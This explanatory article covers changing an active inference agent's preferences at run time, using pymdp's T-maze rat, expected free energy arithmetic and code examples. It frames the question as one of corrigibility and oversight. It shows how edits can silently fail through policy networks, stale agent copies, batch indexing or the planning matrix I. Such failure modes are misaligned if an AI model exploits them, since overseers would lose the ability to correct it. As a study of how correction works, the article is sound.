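# Changing an active inference agent's preferences while it runs: explicit preference vectors and amortized networks

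## Active inference and the claim that correction means editing a vector

Active inference is a framework for describing and building agents that perceive and act by probabilistic inference. Karl Friston and others developed it in theoretical neuroscience as an account of the brain, and researchers now also use it to program robots and simulated agents. The framework centers on the agent's generative model, a probability model of how hidden states of the world arise, how they change under the agent's actions and what observations they produce. This model also encodes the agent's preferences. To choose an action, the agent predicts what it would observe under each available course of action and favors the one whose predicted observations best match those it prefers, with some credit for actions that would teach it about its surroundings.

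Most active inference simulations use small agents with a fixed list of possible states and observations. An array of numbers, usually called C, holds the agent's preferences, and a programmer can print and overwrite it. Several researchers have come close to saying that if an agent pursues the wrong thing, changing these numbers will make it pursue the right thing, which would matter for AI safety. Whether they are right depends on how the rest of the agent uses the array. A very small agent is enough to show the parts involved.

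### A rat in a maze

pymdp's *T-Maze Demo*, a tutorial for an open-source Python library, simulates a rat that starts at the center of a T-shaped maze. One arm of the T holds cheese and the other delivers a shock, and the rat starts with no information about which is which. At the foot of the T a cue points to the arm with the cheese. The rat can gamble on an arm straight away or go down and read the cue first. The task entered the field with a 2015 paper by Friston and others, *Active Inference and Epistemic Value*.

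Two hidden facts describe this world: where the rat is (one of five locations) and which arm has the cheese. At each step the rat receives three observations, namely its location, an outcome (nothing, cheese or shock) and a cue (none, left or right). Five arrays make up the rest of the agent:

- A holds the probability of each observation given each hidden state. In the simplest version of the demo, a rat in the left arm observes cheese with certainty if the cheese is on the left, and the cue is never wrong. The tutorial also has noisier versions.
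- B holds the probability of each next state given the present state and an action. The rat can stay put or move to a neighboring location. The cheese stays where it is for the whole trial.
- C scores each possible observation by how much the agent prefers it. Here "nothing" gets 0, cheese gets 2 and shock gets −3. Every location and every cue gets 0.
- D holds the probabilities of the initial states. The rat certainly starts at the center, and the cheese is equally likely to be in either arm.
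- E holds the probability the agent gives to each course of action before it looks at the expected consequences. The usual name for this is the habit prior. The demo sets no E, so its rat has no habits.

*Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues, 2023) describes E as "a prior preference for specific courses of action". An active inference agent can therefore lean toward the left arm for two unrelated reasons. C may give a high value to the outcomes the agent expects there, or E may favor turning left regardless of what is at the end.

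C is formally a prior probability distribution over observations, written on a logarithmic scale. The rat behaves as if it expected to find cheese and acted to make that expectation come true. Only the differences between C's entries matter, so adding ten to all three outcome scores doesn't change the rat's behavior. Some agents have preferences over hidden states instead. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) treats the preference distribution, over states or observations, as what determines the agent's goal.

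In reinforcement learning, the more common way to train agents, the agent learns to maximize a numerical reward signal. An active inference agent instead treats cheese as another observation. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, conclude that how rewarding an outcome is depends on the agent, not its environment, and may change for the same agent over time. This is convenient for an operator, who can change what the rat pursues by changing its preferences without altering the maze.

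### How the rat perceives, scores and acts

Heins, Millidge and colleagues (2022) describe the agent's routine in *pymdp* as a loop. The agent receives an observation from the environment, updates its probabilities for the hidden states and then for its possible courses of action, and picks an action, which produces the next observation.

Perception uses A, B and D. Before the rat has read the cue, it gives each arm a probability of one half of holding the cheese. According to A, the cue points left only when the cheese is on the left, so once the rat sees it point left, the probability for the left arm goes to one. Perception does not use C. Heins and colleagues write that preferences "only come into play during policy selection".

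In these small agents, a policy is a candidate sequence of actions. The demo's rat considers sequences two actions long. For each one, it uses B to predict where it would end up and A to predict what it would observe there. It then scores the policy by how well those observations match its preferences in C and how much information the policy should yield. This score is the policy's expected free energy, and lower is better. The agent multiplies the scores by the policy precision, or gamma, which sets how strongly they count against the habits in E. It then combines them with E to get a probability for each policy, and draws its next action from these probabilities.

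At the start, each arm is equally likely to hold cheese, valued at 2, or a shock, valued at −3. Entering one therefore has an expected value of −0.5, which is worse than finding nothing. Reading the cue brings no cheese, but it shows which arm is safe. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, isolate this effect in a simplified maze with three actions (left, right, cue), where the agent cannot leave an arm after entering it. They let the agent plan only one step ahead, so it cannot foresee that the cue will lead to cheese later. Reading the cue is still the best first move because it yields one bit of information, the answer to one fifty-fifty question, while entering an arm yields none.

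So C alone never determines the rat's behavior. When Sajid and colleagues removed the reward signal from a simulated task, their active inference agent kept seeking information about its surroundings. If an operator sets every entry of C to zero, the agent no longer prefers one outcome to another, but it still explores.

Suppose someone swaps the 2 and the −3 just after the rat has read the cue. The rat's probabilities about the maze and its predictions of where each sequence of actions leads stay the same. Only the scores change. The sequences that end in the shock now score best. The rat has no habits to hold it back, so it heads for the shock, using what it learned about where the cheese is.

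### Working it out each time, or answering from a trained network

The swap works because the rat plans at decision time, computing its scores from the current C each time it acts. This can take a lot of computation. With five possible moves, there are 25 sequences of two actions and nearly ten million sequences of ten. For larger problems, many designers instead train a neural network in advance on many situations, with a signal of which actions do well in them. Training adjusts the network's weights until it gives a good action in a single pass. The computation is then amortized, meaning that it is done during training so that each later decision takes little. (For such agents, "policy" can mean the rule the network has learned, which maps states to actions, as well as a sequence of actions.) A deep active inference agent, which is built from neural networks, may have a policy network that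 outputs action probabilities and a critic that outputs estimated expected free energy.

Suppose a rat's policy network was trained while cheese had a value of 2 in C, and it learned to go left when the cue points left. If that network alone chooses the action, swapping the numbers in C changes none of its weights, and the rat keeps going to the cheese until somebody retrains it. C can still be read and edited, but the agent used it only during training.

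Sajid and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that planning makes the practical difference. On FrozenLake, a grid game in which an agent must cross ice to a goal without falling into a hole, they compared an active inference agent with two reinforcement learners. One was a Q-learning agent, which stores a learned value for each action in each situation, and the other was a Bayesian agent that learns a model of its environment. All three coped when the environment stayed the same. When it changed, they credit the active inference agent's online planning with keeping its behavior optimal. The test changed the environment, whereas an edit to C changes the preference, so the result supports the idea by analogy at most. It also hints that planning matters more than whether an agent is labeled active inference or reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning agent that plans by consulting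 an explicit reward function at every decision should be just as easy to redirect as the rat.

### The claim and its proponents

In testable form, the claim is that an operator can change what a running active inference agent pursues by overwriting entries of C, and that the agent's behavior will follow the new entries from its next decision onward, without retraining or changes anywhere else. None of the claim's proponents states it in quite those words. They argue for parts of it, which vary considerably in strength.

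Wilson and colleagues make the most recent and most ambitious contribution. They define agency in AI systems by three requirements: an agent acts on beliefs and desires, its actions follow rationally from them, and an outsider can explain the actions by tracing them back to those beliefs and desires. In active inference, they argue, the desires are the preferences over observations and the beliefs are the agent's probabilities, and "an observer can inspect each of these components" to explain the agent's actions. They contrast this with "end-to-end deep policies", networks trained as one piece from input to action. They add that when an active inference agent behaves strangely, the fault must lie in wrong beliefs, unusual preferences or bad assumptions in the model, and never in the decision mechanism, which always minimizes expected free energy. This is attractive to anyone hoping to repair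 an agent, because every fault could then be traced to a specific component.

The paper then argues that as agents gain more control over their surroundings, "governance must shift from external control to internal modulation", meaning acting on the agent's preferences. It supports this with a measure called empowerment, which is roughly how many distinguishable results an agent's actions can bring about, counted in bits. At the start of the paper's small maze, the rat has one bit, since left and right look alike to it. After the cue it has about 1.6 bits, because all three actions now lead to different observations. In an arm of the maze it has zero. The paper assigns external constraints to agents with no empowerment and preference-based governance to agents with a lot.

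This calculation is weak support for the conclusion. It shows how information increases control, but it contains no edit to a preference, so it cannot show that editing preferences governs anything. The three levels all describe the same rat, a step or two apart, with the same C. The trap supports a different conclusion about edits, which is that they work only through choices that are still open. A rat already shut in an arm will observe the same thing whatever it does, so rewriting its C at that point has no effect on what happens.

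Earlier statements of the claim are more about inspecting a model than editing it. In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, a white paper on the future of AI, Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022) say that systems with explicit generative models are "explicitly queryable" and that people can examine their inferences "forensically" to find and address bias. Albarracin and colleagues say that the factors in a generative model are "explicitly labeled", so that what each contributes "can be read directly off its structure". They propose an architecture on this basis but do not build it, and they expect the auditor to be fluent in such models. The argument has also reached people who work on AI alignment. LessWrong's *free energy principle* entry records the view that active inference favors explicit and hence more interpretable representations of belief. All this may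 be right, but being able to read a representation does not establish that editing it will change the system as intended.

*Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) comes closest to the claim that correction means editing a vector. It simulates a self-driving car deciding whether to cross into the right lane. A full center line forbids crossing, and other drivers will honk if the car crosses anyway. A siren means that an emergency vehicle needs room, and the law then requires the car to move over. The car's preference vector, C, has separate entries for ordinary and emergency conditions. The preference for the right lane is mild in ordinary conditions and much stronger in emergencies, with a dislike of honking in both. When the line was full, the car stayed in its lane without a siren and crossed with one, despite the honking.

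The paper calls such mechanisms "safety valves" and says one could fit preferences to a particular person "in a straightforward way by adjusting the precision of prior preferences in C". Precision here means how sharply the preferences favor some outcomes over others. The paper does not test that adjustment, and nobody edits C in the simulation. The designers wrote both sets of entries beforehand, and the car's inference about the siren selects between them. The simulation does show that behavior follows C within a single run, when the relevant entries change and the agent plans from them. The paper also acknowledges that the model was designed for one task and does not learn from experience.

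Friston and Albarracin co-wrote all four papers, and three of the four list an affiliation with VERSES, a company that develops active inference software. This overlap isn't evidence against the claim, but the papers are not fully independent, so their agreement adds little to what each one shows.

### Why it would matter for corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the default incentives a rational agent has to resist. They consider programmers likely to specify a complicated goal incorrectly on the first try, in which case somebody will need to change it while the agent is running. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes corrigible goals as ones that allow changes "requested through designated channels".

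An agent could accept every correction without resistance and still behave as before, because the numbers its operators changed were not the ones that drove its behavior. If the numbers in C did drive behavior, active inference would provide a ready-made channel for correction that is short, legible and usable while the agent runs. The incentive to resist correction is a separate problem. Making sure that a correction changes the right numbers is as much a problem for the rat as for larger agents, but the rat has no incentive to resist because its actions are moves in a maze and cannot change its own C.

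### Four conditions

For an edit to C to correct an agent, four things have to hold.

1. The preference sits in a place one can find. In pymdp it does: the rat's taste for cheese is one number in a short list. In an agent whose policy network has absorbed the preference, the same taste is spread over the weights, and no entry corresponds to it.

2. The entry means what the operator thinks it means. C scores observations, so the "cheese" entry covers whatever produces the cheese observation, including a convincing picture of cheese. The entries are also relative. An operator who lowers cheese from 2 to 0, hoping to make the rat indifferent between the arms, will find that it still picks the cheese arm once it has read the cue, because the shock still stands at −3. In a large model, with many kinds of observation, such misreadings are harder to catch, and Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently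 Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, considers numeric preference arrays no more transparent there than network weights.

3. Every part that selects actions reads it. The scores do. E does not, and a strong habit can outvote a new preference, all the more so when gamma is low. A policy network that acts without consulting the scores does not read C either. If the network only proposes a few candidates for the planner to score, the edit reaches the choice among those candidates and no others, and the action that the new preference calls for may be missing from the list.

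4. The change lasts. Discrete agents can learn their arrays from experience, by keeping running tallies called Dirichlet counts, and this can extend to preferences. Sajid and colleagues present it as an advantage that an agent can learn to prefer the outcomes it finds it can achieve, and Constant and colleagues suggest learning parameters from how often outcomes occur, so that the agent picks up local norms. An operator who lowers the cheese entry in an agent of this kind may come back to find it rising again, since the rat has by then seen a good deal of cheese.

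## How a changed preference vector changes a decision

All four conditions hold for a rat that plans at every step, has no habits and never updates its own C, so the claim is literally true for that rat. Simple arithmetic is enough to check it, and also shows why some edits have a smaller effect than an operator expects and others a larger one.

### Two ways to write the score

The entries of C have to become probabilities before the rat can compare them with its predictions. The softmax function does this by raising e to the power of each entry and dividing each result by the total, so the final values are positive and sum to one. The *Control* page of pymdp's documentation describes C as a list of "relative log probabilities" that goes through a softmax before use.

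Write $P_C(o)$ for the resulting probability of an observation $o$. Write $Q(o|\pi)$ and $Q(s|\pi)$ for the probabilities the rat gives to future observations and hidden states if it follows policy $\pi$, and $P(o|s)$ for the probabilities in A. The expected free energy $G$ of a policy then has two usual forms. The first is risk plus ambiguity:

$$G(\pi) = D_{KL}[Q(o|\pi)\,\|\,P_C(o)] + \mathbb{E}_{Q(s|\pi)}\,H[P(o|s)]$$

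The first term, risk, is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only when the rat predicts exactly the mix of observations it prefers. Ambiguity is the uncertainty (entropy, $H$) about the observation that would remain even if the rat knew the hidden state. For example, a cue in poor light has high ambiguity.

The second form is negative expected utility minus information gain:

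$$G(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{Q(o|\pi)}[\ln P_C(o)] - \mathbb{E}_{Q(o|\pi)}\,D_{KL}[Q(s|o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s|\pi)]$$

Utility is the log-probability that C gives to an observation, averaged over the observations the rat predicts. Information gain is how far the rat expects the observation to shift its probabilities for the hidden states. The two forms are equal as long as the rat updates those probabilities exactly. Risk equals negative utility minus the entropy of the predicted observations. Subtracting ambiguity from that entropy leaves the uncertainty about observations that comes from not knowing the state, which equals the information gain. pymdp computes the second form.

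C appears only in the utility term, so changing it doesn't affect the information gain of any policy. A rat with an edited C therefore still goes to read the cue if it needs to. For a policy of several steps, the planner adds up the scores of the steps. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* also subtracts novelty terms, which credit a policy for what the agent would learn about the arrays A and B by following it. These terms matter for agents that learn A and B, and they don't contain C either.

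### From scores to a choice

pymdp documents the next step as a softmax of the negative expected free energy times gamma, plus the logarithm of the habit prior:

$$Q(\pi) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(-\gamma\,G(\pi) + \ln E(\pi)\big)$$

For any two policies, this fixes the odds between them:

$$\ln\frac{Q(\pi_1)}{Q(\pi_2)} = \gamma\,\big[G(\pi_2)-G(\pi_1)\big] + \ln\frac{E(\pi_1)}{E(\pi_2)}$$

When E is flat, meaning that it gives every policy the same probability, the last term is zero and only the gap in expected free energy counts. (A lopsided E can outweigh the gap, as a later section explains.)

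The sign of a running agent's scores is easy to misread. pymdp returns the negative expected free energy and notes that other software often calls this quantity G, so there a higher G is better, while in most papers a lower one is. An operator who confuses the two conventions will conclude that a successful edit has backfired. Notation has been a wider problem in this field. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024) includes an appendix for readers who already know the literature but still struggle with its derivations.

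Each time the rat chooses, pymdp's planning function takes C as an argument, along with A, B, E and the current state probabilities, and computes the policy probabilities from scratch. Only the state probabilities carry over from one step to the next, and they don't depend on C. So an edit to C takes effect at the next decision, without any learning, provided it reaches the copy of C that the planner reads. The next section explains how to make sure it does in software.

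Heins and colleagues describe a fuller variant of the planning calculation that also subtracts a term F, which measures how badly each policy explains the observations so far. F doesn't contain C, but it makes plans improbable if the rat has already departed from them. Once the rat has gone down to the cue, a plan that began with a move to the left has a low probability, whatever values C now holds.

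### The edit in numbers

Suppose the rat has read the cue and is certain the cheese is on the left. To keep the sums short, suppose also that each arm is one move away, and that the rat plans one move ahead and can only go left or right. Gamma is 1 and E is flat. C starts as (0, 2, −3) for nothing, cheese and shock. The operator then swaps the last two entries.

| Outcome | C before | Probability | Cost in nats | C after | Probability | Cost in nats |
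|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.118 | 2.133 | 0 | 0.118 | 2.133 |
| Cheese | 2 | 0.876 | 0.133 | −3 | 0.006 | 5.133 |
| Shock | −3 | 0.006 | 5.133 | 2 | 0.876 | 0.133 |

The cost is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). The rat already knows where everything is, so neither arm offers information, and the expected free energy of each arm is the cost of what the rat would find there. Before the edit, this is 0.133 for left and 5.133 for right. The difference of 5 nats gives odds of $e^5$, or about 148 to 1, in favor of going left, which is a probability of 0.993. The edit swaps the two scores, so the probability of going left drops to 0.007.

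With gamma at 1, a rat that draws its action from these probabilities will still enter the wrong arm about once in 150 decisions, both before and after the edit. In practice the odds are usually far more lopsided, because pymdp's planning function sets gamma to 16 by default, which turns 5 nats into 80 and the odds into more than $10^{34}$ to 1. Longer plans also increase the odds. If the rat plans two moves and would stay in the arm it enters, the preferred or disliked outcome counts at both steps, so the odds rise to about 22,000 to 1 even with gamma at 1.

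This makes gradual edits misleading. If, instead of swapping entries, the operator lowers cheese in small steps from 2 toward −4 and leaves shock at −3, the gap between the arms shrinks from 5 nats to 1 by the time cheese reaches −2. With gamma at 16, the odds for the cheese arm are still almost nine million to 1, so nobody watching the rat would notice a change. At −4, the odds are almost nine million to 1 the other way. By default, pymdp takes the most probable action instead of drawing one at random, so the switch is just as abrupt at any gamma. An operator who tries a small edit first may see no effect, conclude that the agent ignores C, and then overshoot.

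### Relative values, scale and trade-offs

Only differences between entries affect the rat's choices, because the softmax cancels any number added to all of them. But changing a single entry changes every probability. If the operator raises cheese from 2 to 4, its log-probability rises only from −0.133 to −0.019, since it was already close to the maximum of zero, while the log-probabilities of nothing and of shock each fall by 1.886. The difference between cheese and nothing grows by exactly 2, as intended. However, someone who monitors the raw scores will see the score of a plan that leads to nothing get much worse, although nobody changed the entry for nothing. An alarm that goes off when expected free energy passes a fixed threshold would need a new threshold after every edit.

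Multiplying C by a positive factor can change behavior even though the order of the preferences stays the same. Suppose the operator blocks the way to the cue before the rat has read it. The rat, again planning one move ahead, can stay in the center and find nothing, which has a value of 0, or enter an arm, which has an average value of −0.5. But the rat also learns where the cheese is by entering either arm, and this information is worth 0.69 nats. Entering an arm is therefore better than staying by 0.19, so the rat favors it. If the operator doubles every entry of C, the average value of entering an arm becomes −1 while the information is still worth 0.69, so staying is better by 0.31. The favored action changes at a factor of about 1.39.

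Gamma can't produce this reversal because it multiplies utility and information gain by the same factor. Raising gamma and scaling up the preference vector can both make the rat more decisive, but only scaling the preferences changes the balance between utility and information gain. The precision adjustment that Constant and colleagues suggest for their car amounts to scaling the preferences, so it would also affect how readily the car takes a risk to learn something.

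*Prior preferences in active inference agents* compared sharp and mild preferences in agents trained to cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the other. The sharp, or "hard", preference put nearly all the probability on the goal, while the mild, or "soft", preference spread it over the tiles according to their distance from the goal. Without intermediate goals, the soft agents were at the goal 15% of the time and the hard agents 14.2%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because the soft preference also carried information about which tiles were closer to the goal. Each agent also kept the same preferences throughout.

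A low value in C also doesn't prohibit an outcome, because a planner will still risk it when the other possible outcomes are good enough. With shock at −3, a rat that has to choose between finding nothing and entering an arm with a 90% chance of cheese and a 10% chance of shock will favor the arm, which is worth 1.5 on average. The operator would have to set shock below −18 to make the rat decline, or below −198 if the chance of shock were 1%.

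C has a separate list of preferences for each kind of observation, and the planner adds up their contributions, so a preference in one list can outweigh a preference in another. In pymdp's maze, the location and cue lists contain only zeros, so only the outcome list contributes. If the right arm had a 6 in the location list, the rat would walk into the shock there, because 6 minus 3 for the shock is more than the 2 for the cheese. Checking the cheese and shock entries would not reveal the cause, because it is in the location list.

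### Preferences over observations or over states

pymdp's C applies to observations. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, define preferences over hidden states instead, and risk becomes the divergence between the states the agent predicts and the states it prefers. If the agent can see the state directly, the two come to the same thing. Otherwise they can come apart, and an operator has to know which kind the agent has.

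A preference for the hidden state "in the left arm" sends the rat left whether the cheese or the shock is there. To express "wherever the cheese is", the operator has to assign values to combinations of the rat's location and the cheese's location. Separate lists for the two can't do this, because the value of being on the left depends on where the cheese is. However, a preference over states is harder to satisfy with a convincing picture of cheese than a preference over observations, because the rat has to infer that it is really in the arm with the cheese, though that inference can still be wrong.

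Preferences over observations and preferences over states also give the agent different amounts of curiosity. If a rat at the start of the maze plans one move ahead with flat preferences over observations, reading the cue scores 0.69 nats better than staying put. With flat preferences over states, the two options tie. Risk is equal because the rat predicts the same fifty-fifty split over the cheese's location wherever it goes, and ambiguity is zero in both places because the state determines the observation in this maze. An operator who rewrites a preference over observations as one over states, thinking that only the notation changes, can therefore remove the rat's reason to read the cue.

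The operator cannot always convert a preference over observations into an equivalent preference over states. Da Costa and colleagues derive preferences over observations from preferences over states by passing them through the probabilities in A. If the best arm in a noisy maze yields cheese only 80% of the time, no preference over states can give cheese a probability above 0.8, so the 0.876 in the original C has no counterpart. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) raises a related objection to the theory itself. It argues that treating preferences as part of a single target distribution over states and observations, as some authors do, restricts which preferences are valid and leads to a definition of expected free energy that nobody has yet justified. pymdp still computes a score for any C it receives, so it can accept an edit that has no clear meaning in some versions of the theory.

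### Preferences as rewards

Da Costa and colleagues also show how to turn a reward function into preferences. Let $R(s)$ be the reward for being in state $s$. They define the preferred probability of that state as

$$C_\beta(s) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(s))}{\sum_{s'} \exp(\beta R(s'))}$$

This is the Boltzmann distribution, with reward in place of negative energy. The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent is drawn to high rewards. Taking logarithms gives $\ln C_\beta(s) = \beta R(s)$ plus a constant that can be ignored. So a preference array in log form is a table of rewards multiplied by $\beta$, and one can read any such array as a reward function or write any reward function as an array.

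In a fully observed world, the agent's expected free energy is $-\beta$ times the expected reward, minus the entropy of its future states, so the agent favors a wider spread of outcomes as well as higher expected reward. For example, it might have to choose between a certain reward of 2 and a coin flip between one state worth 2 and another worth 1.5. With $\beta$ at 1, it prefers the coin flip, which loses 0.25 in expected reward but gains 0.69 in entropy. It switches to the certain reward once $\beta$ exceeds about 2.8. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the limit of infinite $\beta$, the action sequences with the lowest expected free energy also maximize expected reward, and entropy only decides between sequences with equal expected reward. They assume that the agent knows how its actions change the world and infers hidden states exactly.

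Even then, the standard way of choosing actions is guaranteed to be optimal only one step ahead. The agent adds up the probabilities of all plans that start with a given action, including plans it would never go on to follow. For example, suppose one action leads to one excellent plan, with a negative expected free energy of 2, and nine disastrous ones, while another leads to ten mediocre plans at 0. With gamma at 1, the first action gets a weight of about 7.4 and the second gets 10, so the agent picks the second. A recursive method called sophisticated inference avoids this by working backward from the last step and assuming that the agent will choose well at each later one. Da Costa and colleagues prove it optimal for any finite number of steps, under the same assumptions. pymdp includes it, but its *Validating Sophisticated Inference (SI) Planning Algorithm using the T-Maze Task* lists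 the standard method as the default. An operator can therefore write the right preferences and still see the agent choose badly because of its planning method, in which case editing C further is the wrong fix.

Because of C's link to reward, a wrong correction to C is as dangerous as a wrong reward, and C is hard to specify for the same reasons. Suppose an operator thinks the rat eats too much and lowers its preference for cheese from 2 to −10. This works as long as the rat can stay in the center. If it has to enter an arm, it now chooses the shock over the cheese at odds of about 1,100 to 1 with gamma at 1, because the shock's preference value of −3 is higher than −10.

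The rat will also be good at finding the shock, because the edit doesn't change its model of the maze. An agent that has to be retrained on a new reward may show signs of trouble during retraining, but when the preference vector is edited directly, there can be no sign until the agent acts.

pymdp computes the policy probabilities in one call and picks the action in another, so an operator can easily check a new C by running the planner with it and looking at the probabilities before letting the rat move. For the overfed rat, this check reveals the mistake only if the operator thinks to try a situation in which the rat can't stay in the center.

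## Changing preferences in running software

After working out the right preference values, an operator has to get them to the planner. In a small program this takes a line or two of code. A larger program may hold several copies of the preferences, run the simulation as one compiled call that can't be interrupted, or have other fields that still encode the old goal. The details depend on the toolkit, and pymdp has two versions that work differently.

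### Assigning to the field in older pymdp

The first versions of pymdp use NumPy, Python's standard library for numerical arrays. The designer fills in A, B, C and D and passes them to the agent's constructor, as Heins does in *Tutorial 2*. The result is an ordinary Python object, and anyone with access to it can replace a field while it runs. These lines swap the values of cheese and shock, which are in the second of the rat's three lists (Python counts from zero):

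```python
new_C = copy.deepcopy(agent.C)
new_C[1] = np.array([0.0, -3.0, 2.0])   # nothing, cheese, shock
agent.C = new_C
```

The first line makes a copy because two agents built from the same array may share it, and changing an entry in place would then change both. After the assignment, every part of the program that refers to this agent uses the new C at the next decision. The agent keeps its current beliefs, so the rat still knows what it learned from the cue. Building a new agent with the new C would lose those beliefs unless someone copied them over.

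### Replacing the agent in pymdp 1.0.0

For version 1.0.0 the developers rebuilt the library on JAX, which compiles numerical Python code so that it runs faster. They kept the old code under the name `pymdp.legacy`, and pymdp's *Release Notes* describe the new workflows as "more functional than mutable". The agent is now a module from Equinox, a companion library to JAX. pymdp's *NumPy/legacy to JAX Migration* tells users not to assign to its fields and to call `eqx.tree_at`, which leaves the original agent alone and returns a new one with the chosen field replaced. The guide shows this for A and B. The same pattern for C is:

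```python
outcomes = agent.C[1].at[0].set(jnp.array([0.0, -3.0, 2.0]))
new_C = [agent.C[0], outcomes, agent.C[2]]
agent = eqx.tree_at(lambda x: (x.C,), agent, (new_C,))
```

The last line makes the name `agent` refer to the new object. Without `agent =`, the line would create a corrected agent and then discard it. Anything else that holds the old object, such as a second variable or a planner running in another thread, keeps the old preferences, so a rat controlled through the old object still goes for the cheese. With the NumPy version, all of them would have used the new preferences.

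A compiled function can also keep using an old C. If the function reads the agent from the surrounding program instead of taking it as an argument, JAX builds the agent's arrays into the compiled code as constants, and reassigning `agent` doesn't change them. Passing the agent in as an argument avoids the problem.

The old agent still exists under the new arrangement, so an operator can compare it with the new agent before switching and go back if the edit was a mistake. Replacing the agent also doesn't erase what the rat knows, because the program now passes the current beliefs to the planner at each decision.

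### One set of preferences per agent

The `.at[0]` in the code above selects an agent, not an outcome. The JAX version can simulate a batch of agents in parallel, so its arrays have an extra leading axis with one position per agent. Even a single rat's outcome preferences form an array with one row and three columns. Someone who writes `agent.C[1].at[1].set(-3.0)` to lower the value of cheese is therefore trying to update a second rat, which doesn't exist. JAX skips out-of-bounds updates without raising an error, so C doesn't change.

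In pymdp's *Graph worlds* notebook, where two agents search a network of locations for an object, the same mistake would erase one agent's preference. The notebook gives the agents a preference for seeing the object with `C[1].at[1].set(1.0)` before creating them. Applied to the finished agents' C, that expression would set every entry in the second agent's list to 1, so that agent would no longer prefer seeing the object. The index `.at[:, 1]` changes the object's value for both agents, and `.at[0, 1]` changes it for the first agent alone.

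Separate rows let an operator try a correction on one agent before applying it to the rest. But after seeing that agent behave properly, the operator may forget to correct the others.

### Compiled runs

pymdp's `rollout()` function runs the whole loop of perception, planning, action and response from the environment for a fixed number of steps. According to pymdp's *Using rollout() for compiled active inference loops*, it takes an agent, an environment, the number of steps and a random key, plus optional settings such as a starting state or a custom planning function. None of these lets anyone send in a new C after the call has started. A programmer could perhaps write a planning function that switches preferences at a certain step, but would have to choose that step in advance. An operator who notices at step 50 of a 1,000-step rollout that the rat wants the wrong thing has to wait for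 the end or stop the program.

One solution is to divide the run into short pieces and edit between them:

```python
last, info = rollout_jit(agent, env, 10, key1)
agent = eqx.tree_at(lambda x: (x.C,), agent, (new_C,))
last, info = rollout_jit(agent, env, 10, key2, initial_carry=last)
```

Here `rollout_jit` is the compiled version of `rollout()`, and `last` holds the state at the end of the previous piece. The third line may undo the edit without raising an error. The release notes mention "updated-agent carries", which suggests that `last` can include the agent as well as its surroundings. If it does, the old agent inside `last` may replace the corrected one. The operator should check whether `last` contains an agent and, if so, replace that agent's C too.

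The other solution is to write the loop by hand. pymdp's `infer_and_plan()` function runs a single step, taking the agent and returning it with the chosen action, so a user can correct the agent before any step. pymdp's guide recommends `rollout()` for environments written in JAX because it is simpler and less error-prone, and suggests manual loops mainly for environments that JAX can't compile or for custom effects at each step. Being able to correct the agent before any step seems a good enough reason to accept a slower loop.

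New values in C don't require recompilation, because C is part of the agent's ordinary data. Recompilation is needed when a field that JAX treats as fixed changes, such as the model's dimensions, the dependencies between its parts or the number of policies, which are the migration guide's examples. Adding a fourth outcome to the maze, such as stale cheese, would therefore trigger a recompilation, but making the rat dislike fresh cheese would not. The number of steps in a rollout is also fixed at compilation, so dividing a run into pieces of equal length avoids extra recompilations.

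C can also have one row for each step of a plan, counted from the current decision rather than from the start of the run. If the operator puts a new preference in the third row, the rat will apply it at every decision to the third step of each plan it considers. The operator therefore can't use that row to schedule a change for the third step of the run.

### Inductive planning and the goal that stays behind

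A planner that looks only a few moves ahead can't see a distant goal, and looking further quickly gets expensive. Version 1.0.0 of pymdp has a shortcut for this, inductive planning. In the announcement of the release, Heins describes it as adding "backward goal-reachability constraints" to planning, and recommends it for long tasks in which actions have predictable results. It has three steps:

1. The designer marks the goal in an array H, which has a 1 for each hidden state the agent should reach and a 0 for every other state.
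2. The toolkit works backward from the goal through B, ignoring transitions below a threshold probability. It records which states can reach the goal in one step, in two, and so on up to a set depth. The resulting matrix, I, has a row for each number of steps and a column for each state.
3. When the planner scores policies, it uses I to penalize those that leave the route to the goal.

The function that computes I takes H, B, the threshold and the depth, but not C. According to pymdp's reference pages, the planning function takes C and I as separate arguments. An operator who edits only C therefore leaves the old goal in I.

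pymdp's grid-world notebook shows how much this can matter. Its agents live on a seven-by-seven grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, and they plan one move ahead. The notebook sets C and H on separate lines from the same goal, so at the start they agree. One agent walks from the center to the corner in six moves. C is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, so it can't distinguish between the neighboring squares until the agent is next to the goal. The notebook also switches off the credit for information. That leaves I as the only thing steering the agent for the first five moves.

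The notebook doesn't edit C during a run, but a three-by-three grid is small enough to work out what would happen. Suppose the agent is in the center, the goal is the bottom right corner, and the operator moves the 1 in C to the top left corner. The new C gives all four neighboring squares a value of 0, so it doesn't distinguish between them. According to I, the squares to the right and below are one step from the old goal, while the other two are three steps away. The agent goes right or down, then enters the old goal and stays there, although its value in C is now 0.

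Even an agent that starts one step from the new goal may turn around and cross the grid to the old one. The penalty for leaving the route depends on a parameter called epsilon, which is 0.001 by default. If the penalty is the natural logarithm of epsilon, it comes to 6.9 nats, while stepping into the new goal is worth only 1 nat more than the alternatives.

What the agent in the center does depends on which fields the operator replaces:

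| Fields replaced | Where the agent goes | What can change this later |
|---|---|---|
| C | Old goal | Nothing, since any new I also comes from the old H |
| C and H | Old goal | If the agent learns B, the next update computes I from the new H, and the agent turns around |
| C and I | New goal | If the agent learns B, the next update computes I from the old H, and the agent goes back |
| C, H and I | New goal | Nothing, as long as H stays the same |

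The middle rows follow from the migration guide's description of learning, in which pymdp writes a new I back into the agent along with the new A and B. The case in the third row is probably the most dangerous, because the correction works when the operator tests it but fails later.

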